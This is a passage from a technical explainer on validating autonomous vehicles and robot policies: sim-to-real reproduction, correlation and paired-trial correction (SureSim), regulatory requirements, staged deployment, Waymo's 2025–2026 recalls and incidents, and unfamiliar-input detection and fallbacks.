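A simulated failure establishes that a particular version of the software can fail in a particular simulator. To show that the real system has the fault, testers have to reproduce it outside the simulator. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a real car, a test track in California and a detailed simulated copy of the track. A practical procedure combines their method with checks for the problems described above:

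1. Rerun the failure at least ten times in the same simulator, some of them with shorter time steps, and record how often it recurs.
2. Change the speeds and timings slightly. A crash that needs a pedestrian to walk at exactly 1.37 metres a second will be rare in use and almost impossible to stage.
3. Run the scenario in a second simulator. If the failure disappears, find out whether the movements or the detections changed.
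4. Check records of real traffic to see whether the triggering condition occurs, and how often.
5. Sort the failures into types and choose a few of each for the track, together with some scenarios that the system handled safely.
6. Stage the chosen scenarios several times with dummies or inflatable cars, and record the position of everything that moves. If this is too dangerous, feed the simulated sensor data to the vehicle's real computer on a test bench, or drive the real car among virtual vehicles.
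7. Put the recorded movements back into the simulator and compare the results. If a dummy started half a second late, that alone may explain why the failure did not recur.
8. After a repair, repeat the original test and search again for failures nearby.

In Fremont and colleagues' scenario, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started across the road, hesitated and then continued. The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they waited. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 percent were also unsafe on the track, and in one run the car hit the pedestrian dummy. The track results matched the simulation in 93.3 percent of the cases it had rated safe. These percentages could come from as few as 8 unsafe and 15 safe cases, and they cover only one car at one intersection, so they are a rough guide at best.

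A simulated failure that does not recur on the track may still be real. For example, a car that fails in 30 percent of runs has about a 17 percent chance of completing five runs without a failure. Cases that were safe in simulation are worth staging too, because about one in 15 of them turned out to be unsafe on the track.

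## Checking how well simulated results predict real ones

Fremont and colleagues compared simulation with reality one case at a time, by staging simulated crashes and safe passes on a track. Developers more often run several policies in both settings and check whether the average scores agree. The same simulator can do well on one check and badly on the other, because it can be accurate in three separate ways: ranking the policies correctly, giving each policy the right success rate (so that the performance gap is small), and predicting which trials will fail.

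A developer choosing among ten versions of a policy needs a simulator only to rank them correctly. A buyer deciding whether the chosen version is good enough to use needs it to predict the real success rate, and an engineer looking for the cause of failures needs it to predict the results of individual trials.

### A perfect ranking with every rate wrong

The optimistic world model described earlier, which turned half of the real failures into successes, would score four policies like this:

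| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 80% |
| D | 80% | 90% |

The simulated rates put the policies in the right order, but each is 10 to 40 points too high. A buyer who needs 85 percent would accept policy D, even though its real rate is below that.

Most studies measure agreement with the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

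where xᵢ and yᵢ are the simulated and real scores of policy i, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the policies. It equals 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. In the table it is exactly 1. Subtracting the averages removes any constant error, and dividing by the spread removes any error of scale, so the formula cannot detect either. Spearman's correlation, the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, is also 1.

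Correct success rates don't guarantee correct predictions of single trials either. A simulator could ignore the scene and generate each outcome at random, using the policy's true success rate as the probability of success. Over thousands of runs, its success rates and ranking of policies would be right. But in trials where it predicted that policy C would fail, the real policy would fail 40 percent of the time, the same as in its other trials.

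### Evidence on ranking

The exploits mentioned earlier, in which robots took shortcuts through forbidden spaces, can distort a simulated ranking of policies because some policies find them and others don't. Still, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies as having found a good correlation between simulated and real rankings. One is a 2020 study by Kadian and colleagues on whether evaluation in simulation predicts real-world performance.

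SIMPLER (2024) tests vision-language-action models in simulated scenes. It fits the simulated robot's movements to the real robot's and edits the images to look like the real camera's. The models' ranking in simulation matched their ranking on the real robot.

SIMPLER copied only four scenes from Bridge, a collection of real robot demonstrations. For *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automatically built 70 scenes from the same collection, and every policy they compared scored much higher in SIMPLER's four scenes. They concluded that SIMPLER may overestimate performance because its scenes are few and unrepresentative. The automatic copies could also be less accurate and therefore harder than the real scenes, but only trials with real robots could determine whether they are.

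Jangir and colleagues compared simulated and real results for three policies on the task of putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both simulation and reality, and the third failed in both. This is weak evidence, because guessing by coin toss would match all three real outcomes one time in eight. Human judges and an AI judge also ranked the policies in the same order, but both judged simulated runs, so their agreement is no evidence about real robots.

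Recent studies have replaced the physics simulator with a world model. Of these, *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest correlation between simulated and real results. The real results came from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people at different sites set up scenes, run policies on real robots and judge the outcomes. Each simulated run began with the camera images from the start of a real RoboArena trial and lasted 30 seconds. GPT-4o, an AI model that can read images, then scored the run from 0 to 5.

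Average scores from 4,186 runs of eight policies had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the real leaderboard. The evaluation took about 100 hours on one high-end GPU.

The individual scores were much less reliable than the ranking. On about 100 runs that people also scored, GPT-4o's average was about one point higher than theirs, and it sometimes marked a run as successful when the scene had hardly changed. The generated objects also tended to fall apart or change shape once the robot touched them. Jeon and colleagues partly avoided this problem by giving credit for progress made before the video broke down. When they counted only complete successes, the Pearson correlation fell to 0.901. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the correlations were 0.944 for the scores and 0.876 for the success rates.

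Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, found similar agreement with much less data. They trained their world models on about 600 recordings per task, which took one person around six hours to make. They tested four kinds of policy, including partly trained versions, on four tasks such as grasping a mug and threading a rope through clips. Each policy started from the same 20 arrangements of objects in the world model and in reality.

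Simulated and real scores rose together on all four tasks, and on three of them the simulated scores tended to be slightly too high. The researchers concluded that a policy that does substantially better in the world model will probably do better in reality. Smaller differences are harder to judge, since a success rate of 50 percent measured over 20 trials has a margin of error of about 22 points. Including partly trained policies probably made the simulated and real scores agree more closely, because such policies are usually much worse than finished ones and so easy to rank.

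### What a correlation over eight policies leaves out

Eight policies are a small sample, however many runs each one completes. If they were a random sample with roughly bell-shaped scores, the 95 percent confidence interval for RoboWorld's correlation of 0.989 would be about 0.94 to 0.998. For the correlation of 0.901 between success rates, it would be about 0.54 to 0.98.

The correlation also depends on how much the policies' real success rates differ. Suppose a simulator misjudges each policy's success rate by a random error that is typically 5 percentage points. If eight policies have real rates spaced evenly from 10 to 80 percent, the correlation will be about 0.98. If their rates are spaced evenly from 86 to 93 percent, it will be about 0.42. Buyers have usually ruled out the poor policies already, so they can expect a correlation closer to 0.42.

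Rare failures hardly affect such a correlation. RoboWorld ran each policy about 520 times on average, so a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs would probably never appear, even if the world model can produce it. At that rate, it would lower the success rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A success rate also treats all failures alike, so dropping a cup counts the same as hitting a person.

A simulator whose results correlate well with real ones at familiar sites may still predict poorly at a new one. If a glossy warehouse floor halved every policy's real success rate, an otherwise accurate simulator without the gloss would still rank the policies correctly, but it would predict success rates twice as high as the real ones. The ranking can also change. In Jangir and colleagues' tests, π0 and X-VLA were the best models in scenes copied from Bridge. In scenes copied from another collection,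 RH20T, X-VLA scored zero and RoboVLM did best, with 19 percent. These results are all simulated, but they show how much a ranking can depend on the choice of scenes.

Wang and colleagues drew their 20 starting arrangements from the same range as their world model's training data, so their test did not cover new conditions. Jeon and colleagues tested unfamiliar places by using an image editor to turn 175 starting images into scenes such as a mine tunnel, a spacecraft and a disaster site, keeping 746 of the edited versions. The policies' scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, which Jeon and colleagues took as a sign that the method could evaluate policies before sending robots to such places.

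But the leaderboard results came from ordinary places, and no robot was tested in a mine. The result shows that the new backgrounds hardly changed the world model's ranking of the policies. If dust and poor light in a real mine would change that order, a high correlation with the ordinary ranking would suggest that the world model's ranking for the mine is wrong.

### Correcting simulated results with paired trials

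To estimate the real success rate of a single policy, the tester needs to know how wrong the simulator is for that policy. Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, measures this with paired trials, in which the same test runs once in reality and once in simulation:

1. Draw a large number of test conditions at random from the conditions of use. A condition might be an object and its position on a table.
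2. Build a simulated copy of each one and run the policy in all of them.
3. Choose a small number of the conditions at random and run the policy there in reality too.
4. For each of these pairs, subtract the simulated score from the real one. The average difference is the correction for the simulator's bias.
5. Add the correction to the average score from the large set of simulations.

As a formula,

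estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − f(xᵢ)]

where f(x) is the simulated score in condition x and Y is the real score. The first sum covers the N conditions tested only in simulation, and the second covers the n pairs.

Suppose a policy averages 0.55 in 60 real trials and 0.70 in the simulated copies of those trials, so the simulator is 0.15 too generous. The policy averages 0.68 in 700 further simulations. The corrected estimate is

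0.68 + (0.55 − 0.70) = 0.53

The estimate is slightly below the real average of 0.55 because simulated results were a little better in the 60 paired conditions than in the other 700. The real trials therefore probably included slightly more easy conditions than usual, and the method corrects for this. The main version of SureSim averages all 760 simulations in the first term, which also gives 0.53 here.

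The method applies prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023 to combine a few reliable measurements with many predictions that are easy to produce. In one use of prediction-powered inference, people classify a few galaxies by eye and a computer program classifies the rest.

The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, because the average real score equals the average simulated score plus the average difference between the two. Even a simulator that declared success at random would not bias the estimate. The simulator's quality affects only how uncertain the estimate is.

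### How much real testing this saves

The typical error of the corrected estimate is

typical error = √[ Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n ]

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely scores vary. With real trials alone, it is √[ Var(Y)/n ]. The simulations can therefore help only if the differences between paired scores vary less than the real scores themselves, which depends on whether the simulator can predict individual trials.

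The averages in the example do not determine how well the simulated results predict the real ones. The table shows two ways the 60 pairs could have turned out, both with 33 real successes and 42 simulated ones.

| | Close match | Loose match |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 33 | 30 |
| Failure in both | 18 | 15 |
| Success only in simulation | 9 | 12 |
| Success only in reality | 0 | 3 |
| Correlation between paired results | 0.72 | 0.50 |
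| Typical error with 700 further simulations | 4.9 points | 6.4 points |

The estimate from the 60 real trials alone has a typical error of 6.4 points. With the close match, adding the simulations reduces that error as much as about 40 extra real trials would. With the loose match, adding them barely reduces it, even though the simulator predicts 45 of the 60 trials correctly.

These correlations are not comparable with RoboWorld's 0.989, which comes from the average scores of eight policies. SureSim's correlation comes from the results of one policy in different conditions. Averaging over hundreds of runs hides errors in predicting individual trials, so a simulator could score close to 1 on RoboWorld's measure and 0 on SureSim's.

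In their main experiment, Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm that had learned to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate. They tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and gave partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and a correlation of 0.72 between the real and simulated scores, 700 further simulations reduced the width of the 90 percent confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160. This saved about a quarter of the real trials otherwise needed for the same precision.

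The researchers then tested π0, which they had fine-tuned to put objects in a box. When the objects started in any of four positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved about a fifth of the real trials. One of those positions was harder than the others, both in simulation and in reality. When the researchers left it out, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method saved no trials.

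In those three easier positions, the real robot had an average score of 0.98, so there was little variation to predict. The variance of the differences was 0.029, about twice the variance of the real scores. This is a problem for anyone testing a nearly reliable system, because the remaining failures are few and often have subtle causes, and the simulator is useful only if it predicts those particular failures.

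Matching the simulated and real runs in each pair more closely can help. Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in both settings because their policies make some random choices. They also replaced each simulated run with the average of 20 runs that started within a 2 cm square around the real starting point, because a tiny shift in an object can change the outcome. They still say the real result is extremely hard to predict from a given starting position, partly because repeated real trials from the same position can differ.

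### Why more simulation stops helping

More simulations reduce only the first term in the formula for the typical error, Var(f)/N. The second term, Var(Y − f)/n, depends on the number of pairs and limits how far the error can fall. With the close match in the table, increasing the further simulations from 700 to 70,000 would cut the typical error only from 4.9 to 4.6 points. Doubling the pairs to 120 instead would cut it to 3.7.

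Badithela and colleagues found the same limit when they reused their simulated objects to produce up to 50,000 more results for π0. SureSim's intervals stopped shrinking within about the first 5,000.

They regard this as a strength, because an interval that kept shrinking would imply more certainty than the real trials could justify. They also tried an alternative method, control variates, in an experiment where a second simulator stood in for reality. Its intervals were sometimes narrow, but they could contain the true average less often as they added simulations.

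To avoid wasted effort, a tester can first run perhaps 20 pairs of simulated and real trials and compare the variance of the paired differences with the variance of the real scores. If the differences vary as much as the real scores do, the tester can improve the simulator or spend the whole budget on real trials. Twenty pairs give only a rough comparison, so slightly lower variance in the differences may be due to chance.

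### Where the test conditions come from

SureSim guarantees that a 90 percent interval will contain the policy's true average performance at least 90 percent of the time, even with few trials. This holds only if the tester draws the test conditions independently and at random from the conditions in which the policy will be used. If the tester draws them from other conditions, the interval describes performance in those conditions instead.

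Suppose all 60 pairs and all the simulations in the invented example used a brightly lit laboratory, but 30 percent of the work in the customer's warehouse is done in dim light. If the policy succeeds 53 percent of the time in bright light and 20 percent in dim light, its success rate in the warehouse is about 43 percent. More laboratory trials would narrow the interval around 53 percent, making that estimate look more reliable even though it would still be too high for the warehouse. A tester who knows how common dim light is can weight the results to match, as in importance sampling, but only if the trials included some dim scenes.

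The additional simulations must also come from the same conditions as the pairs. If they used easier objects and averaged 0.78 instead of 0.68, the estimate would rise to 0.63 with no change in the policy or the simulator.

Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet this requirement. They had real versions of only about 120 objects, so they took additional simulated objects from an online library of 3D models and removed those with no counterpart in the real set. In the experiment with four starting positions, π0's simulated score averaged 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library objects, so the formula above lowers the estimate by almost 5 points. This adjustment is right if the paired objects happened to be easier than usual, but wrong if the library objects are harder than those the robot would encounter.

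The simulator also has to stay fixed once the paired trials begin. If engineers adjust it until it reproduces those 60 results, its bias will be close to zero in those conditions but not in the rest, so the correction will be too small. They can tune the simulator on other real trials first.

To meet these conditions, a tester could choose test scenes at random from a log of jobs at the site where the robot will work, because an engineer who picks them by hand will tend to choose ones that are easy to set up. The log has to be recent and long enough to include the site's slow changes, such as the seasons.

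Even if simulation and reality agree in all 60 pairs, they could still disagree in up to about 5 percent of conditions, at 95 percent confidence. That error rate may be acceptable for a robot that sorts toys, but safety evidence for a driverless car concerns failures that are thousands of times rarer, so a car manufacturer also has to support its simulations in other ways.

### What regulators ask for

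The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted international rules for fully driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must make a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. *ADS* (2026), from the vehicle-rule tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises the proposal for one of the two legal texts, a global technical regulation. The proposal calls for virtual, track and real-world testing, and for monitoring after the vehicles go into use, so simulation is one part of the evidence and cannot replace the others.

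The rules also require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual testing tools, meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News (2026). This requirement covers physical tests, which can also give misleading results if, for example, a pedestrian dummy reflects radar differently from a person.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft's approach as "safety assurance" and contrasts it with relying on explicit performance metrics. The manufacturer has to explain why its evidence supports its safety claims, and auditors examine how it manages safety. Reaching a particular score would not be enough. This suits simulation, because the meaning of a correlation of 0.95 depends heavily on which policies and places were tested. It also leaves more to the judgement of the assessor, who needs to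 know enough about simulators to ask for the paired simulated and real results used to calculate such a figure.

Some of the detail is in a separate guidance document, which includes frameworks for assessing the credibility of simulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters planned to refine the document for a UN working party's session in September 2026.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the European Union's procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The European Commission changed these rules in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, so a manufacturer that planned its tests around the 2022 text should check those tests against the consolidated version of March 24, 2026.

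Assessors may also use simulation for their own checks (confirmatory tests). In April 2026, the Commission proposed an explanation of the relevant paragraph in the draft UN regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Under this explanation, confirmatory tests could be virtual but should stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain (the simulator and the programs that work with it). If a manufacturer has compared its simulator with reality only on dry roads, a virtual test in snow would be hard to justify on those terms until the manufacturer has run paired trials in snow.

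## Putting a system into use and watching for unfamiliar conditions

A system that has passed its simulated and physical tests will still meet conditions that those tests did not include. Developers therefore release vehicles and robots in stages, so that the first unexpected conditions arise while a person can still step in or while only a few machines are running.

### Stages of release

| Stage | What happens | What should permit the next stage |
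|---|---|---|
| Silent running | A person does the job while the system records what it would have done | The records include enough examples of each condition of use, and engineers have explained every dangerous disagreement |
| Supervised use | The system acts, and a trained person can take over | Necessary takeovers are rare in each condition, and the system can reach safety without the supervisor |
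| Narrow conditions | The system works alone within set places, speeds, hours and weather | It stays within those limits, and staff find and repair new faults quickly |
| Wider conditions | The developer adds one condition at a time | The evidence for each new condition is as strong as it was for the old ones |

Silent running, which engineers often call shadow mode, is inexpensive and puts nobody at risk. A hospital can run a sepsis model this way by recording its alerts without showing them to staff. But the system's choices have no effect at this stage, so nobody learns what they would have led to. Other drivers cannot react to a driving system's choices, for example, just as they cannot in a replayed near miss.

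Supervised use reveals more, but a good supervisor takes over before a mistake becomes a crash. Engineers then have to estimate in a simulator what would have happened without the takeover. Supervisors also tend to lose concentration when a system rarely needs them, so a low number of takeovers may partly reflect inattention.

Waymo took similar steps on freeways. Its cars drove on them only with a safety driver until 2024, when the company began driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, first for employees and then for paying customers, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Waymo opened freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, in Miami in May 2026 and in Austin that September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

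Developers also have to repeat some of the earlier stages when they update the software or expand the fleet, because either change can cause new failures on familiar roads.

### How much driving is enough

The simplest evidence for moving to the next stage is a run of trials without a failure. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A tester who has seen no failures can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that

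failure rate ≤ 3/n (approximately)

The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded up. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the failure rate is probably no higher than 1 percent.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this rule to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show that it was no worse. In late 2025 Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). At that pace, 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years, and the company would change the software many times during that time.

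A total number of miles also hides how few of them involved a particular hazard. By spring 2026 Waymo had data from 170 million driverless miles, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. Suppose that 2 percent of those miles were on freeways, and that a car meets one lane closure per 100,000 freeway miles. Both figures are invented. The record would then contain

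170,000,000 × 0.02 / 100,000 = 34 closures

Even if the cars had handled all 34 closures correctly, the upper limit on their failure rate under the 3/n rule would be almost 9 percent per closure. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would require 3,000 closures without a failure, which at the same rates would take 15 billion miles of ordinary driving.

Supervised cars could reach 3,000 closures much sooner by seeking them out. Twenty cars that each passed five closures a day would get there in a month. The closures would have to differ, however, because the rule assumes independent trials, and passing the same row of cones a hundred times is closer to one trial than to a hundred.

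### Waymo's record since December 2025

US manufacturers have to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A recall of driverless cars usually means a software update or new limits on where they run, and the cars often stay in service.

Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because some of its cars slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove on too early. US drivers have to wait while a stopped school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), dated December 10. Its cars have features that keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of August 20 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as obstructing the bus, so the car moved.

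Waymo deployed this release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring staff found the first known event on September 22. Engineers traced the fault in October and updated all 3,067 cars between November 5 and 17. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the Austin school district, which counted every illegal pass of its buses, reported a twentieth citation by December 1, after the repair; in one case, a student was still in the road.

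On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents under review happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is some evidence of a later improvement, but schools were on holiday for part of that time.

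On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and these arrived faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited in the middle of intersections. Waymo stopped its service that evening and resumed it a day later.

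On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross "and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept it away. The same day, Waymo introduced weather controls and map changes that kept its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. It recalled 3,791 cars around May 1 (Los Angeles Times; NHTSA, 2026). As of its May 6 filing, Waymo was still developing a permanent repair. CBS News reported that the company also paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets.

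In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes its cars entering freeway work zones from April onwards. One car on April 11 and five on April 19 failed to recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix and drove past them into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. The next day the company restricted freeway driving again, and on June 8 it decided to recall 3,871 cars.

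Waymo's June update was meant to help its cars recognise work zones, prioritise them over other freeway hazards, and slow down when they might be inside one. The company began installing it on June 16, and all its driverless cars had it by June 29. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, though some accounts say July.

The incursions that led to the next recall began on October 1, about fourteen weeks after the return. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight by November 6. Waymo then narrowed its cars' operating conditions so that they would encounter fewer freeway closures. On November 9, three more cars drove through a coned-off work zone, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo says none of the eleven events caused a collision or an injury.

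In another November incident, a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first rolling roadblock confused him, but he still slowed down and stayed behind the police.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11 and announced it on November 17. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered active work zones. Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways nationwide.

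Waymo filed two recalls on November 19 and announced them the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers's November 30 article reports that each seems to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and for now the only remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. A car that had stopped for an officer lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, moved forward and collided with another vehicle. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less dependable source than a federal filing, dates that crash to May 8. Waymo finished updating the cars on November 6.

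### What went wrong in the software

Only some of these failures involved recognition. The Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, but the San Antonio car detected the water and responded wrongly. The cars also slowed or stopped for school buses before moving off again. For the Bay Area work zones, Waymo blamed wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone. Training on more pictures of floods might have increased the San Antonio car's confidence in detecting water, but it would still have needed a rule to stop.

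The first work-zone fix did not stop the incursions, possibly because it was too specific. The April measures were introduced after cars missed signs on ramps, but in May cars entered from the next lane, between cones. The robot arm in LIBERO-RIG showed a similarly narrow improvement, performing better when the main camera was moved but not when the wrist camera was moved. The June update had broader aims but still did not prevent the autumn incursions. It may have made them rarer, but outsiders cannot calculate the failure rate before or after the update because Waymo's filing gives only the number of failures, not the number of closures that the cars handled correctly.

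The school-bus fault, by contrast, came from a software update rather than any change in the buses. The update altered one part of the software and disrupted another that had worked before. It reached a limited number of cars in August and most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known failure came about a week later. The cars updated in August may have met too few school buses to reveal the fault.

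None of the three filings, on school buses, floods and the spring work zones, mentions training data or simulation, so they do not show whether the cars failed because their training lacked such events, because a simulator misrepresented them, or because engineers chose the wrong response to a situation they had foreseen. Waymo included a flooded street in its demonstrations of its World Model two months before the San Antonio flood, but the driving software may never have been trained or tested on one.

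### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo says its cars' rate of serious crashes is 95 percent lower than that of human drivers, according to Rivers. Its earlier figures were 91 percent in December 2025 and 92 percent in June 2026. NPR reported in December that independent analyses by Ars Technica, a technology news site, and the newsletter Understanding AI supported Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. Those analyses predate the 95 percent figure, so they support the general claim more than the exact number. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, but it compared Waymo with its own past rather than with human drivers.

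The 95 percent figure could be correct and the freeway ban still justified. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over a certain distance and Waymo's cars had 2, which is 95 percent fewer. If the cars also drove into every closed lane they met, and one of those incursions ended in a serious crash, the total would rise to 3 and the reduction would still be 92.5 percent. The statistic doesn't count incursions that end without a collision, including all eleven in the autumn.

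An average also combines risks to different people. A passenger may reasonably care most about the overall crash rate, but a road worker behind a row of cones needs to know how often the cars drive through it. Measuring that risk requires a separate rate, ideally compared with the rate for human drivers at the same kind of closure. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall, though the filing does not give the figures.

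### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A car that could detect an unfamiliar situation could take precautions without identifying it. A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

The simplest detector raises an alarm when the system's confidence is low. It fails when the system is confidently wrong. This happened with the Air Force program, and with Lehmann and colleagues' satellite-image classifiers under heavy simulated cloud.

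Another kind of detector measures how far an input lies from the training examples. A neural network turns each image x into a list of numbers, z(x), and the detector calculates

u(x) = ‖ z(x) − z(xₖ) ‖

where xₖ is the training image whose list is the k-th closest to that of x, with k set to 50, say. The developer can set the threshold with familiar images kept out of training. If 95 percent of them score below the chosen value, the false-alarm rate on similar images will be about 5 percent. The weakness lies in z. A network that learned to find vehicles may have discarded whatever distinguishes deep water from a wet road, so the two will have nearly the same list of numbers.

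A developer can also run two copies of a model and raise an alarm when they disagree. With D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet copies, this alarm would have gone off for 16 percent of the familiar photographs and missed 49 percent of the unfamiliar ones in ObjectNet. Each copy was right on only about 26 percent of ObjectNet, so the two must have agreed on the same wrong answer, raising no alarm, for at least 23 percent of it.

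Even a much better detector raises mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95 percent of those and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the rest will raise more than 500 false alarms for each unfamiliar image it catches.

| In a million images | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 49,995 |

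Only about one alarm in 500 would be real. At ten images a second, the car would have a false alarm every two seconds, far too often to stop or call for help each time. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove many of the false ones, but fewer than if the errors were independent, because successive images are so alike. A higher threshold would also reduce false alarms but cause more misses.

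A detector of this kind measures how unfamiliar something is, not how dangerous it is. It may raise an alarm for a lorry with a strange paint job but not for a school bus, which the car has encountered many times. It would probably have helped little in San Antonio, where the car had already detected the water.

Some hazards are easier to learn about from outside sources than from the car's own sensors. Weather services warn of floods, and road agencies publish planned closures. After the April flood, Waymo used weather controls and changes to its maps. This approach works only for hazards that someone has reported, so it would not help with a row of cones that a crew put out ten minutes ago.

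Staff can also watch the whole fleet for changes that no single car could notice. Waymo's engineers found the cause of the school-bus fault while analysing a rise in such events. If an event normally happens about once a month, chance alone would produce five or more in a month only about 0.4 percent of the time, so five would justify an investigation. But staff have to act quickly on what they find. Waymo finished the update eight weeks after the first known school-bus event, and all 12 citations that it linked to the fault date from those weeks.

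### Stopping, handing over and staying away

Once a system detects unfamiliar conditions, it needs a fallback. It can stop or hand control to a person, and it can also avoid such conditions in the first place.

Stopping in unfamiliar conditions is the obvious choice for a robot arm or a slow vehicle, but it can be dangerous on a freeway. A driver at 65 mph who takes a second and a half to react needs roughly 100 metres to stop behind a stationary car, even with firm braking on a dry road. A driverless car should therefore leave the lane before it stops, which is hardest in a work zone where cones or barriers block the shoulder.

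Many cars stopping at once create a separate problem. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo cars stopped in intersections in 63 reported cases, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. One blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to a text message from the mayor in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Some cars were blocking one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that staff may have to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

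The cars caused gridlock again during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. This time some idled in traffic until their batteries ran out, then blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). The mayor asked California for statewide standards for driverless cars at major events and in emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*).

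Handing over to remote staff causes little delay as long as the cars need help at different times. Waymo told the city that about 70 people were on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 cars each. Suppose each of the 70 can answer one request a minute, and 40 requests normally arrive each minute. If a power cut raises that to 100, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes almost nine minutes to reach a person. This delay can occur even when the staff work at their usual speed and every request is sensible.

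The link to the staff can also fail. Waymo attributes its cars' problems during the power cut to the backlog of requests, whereas CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network went down. Both may have happened. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and blamed the rules that required one.

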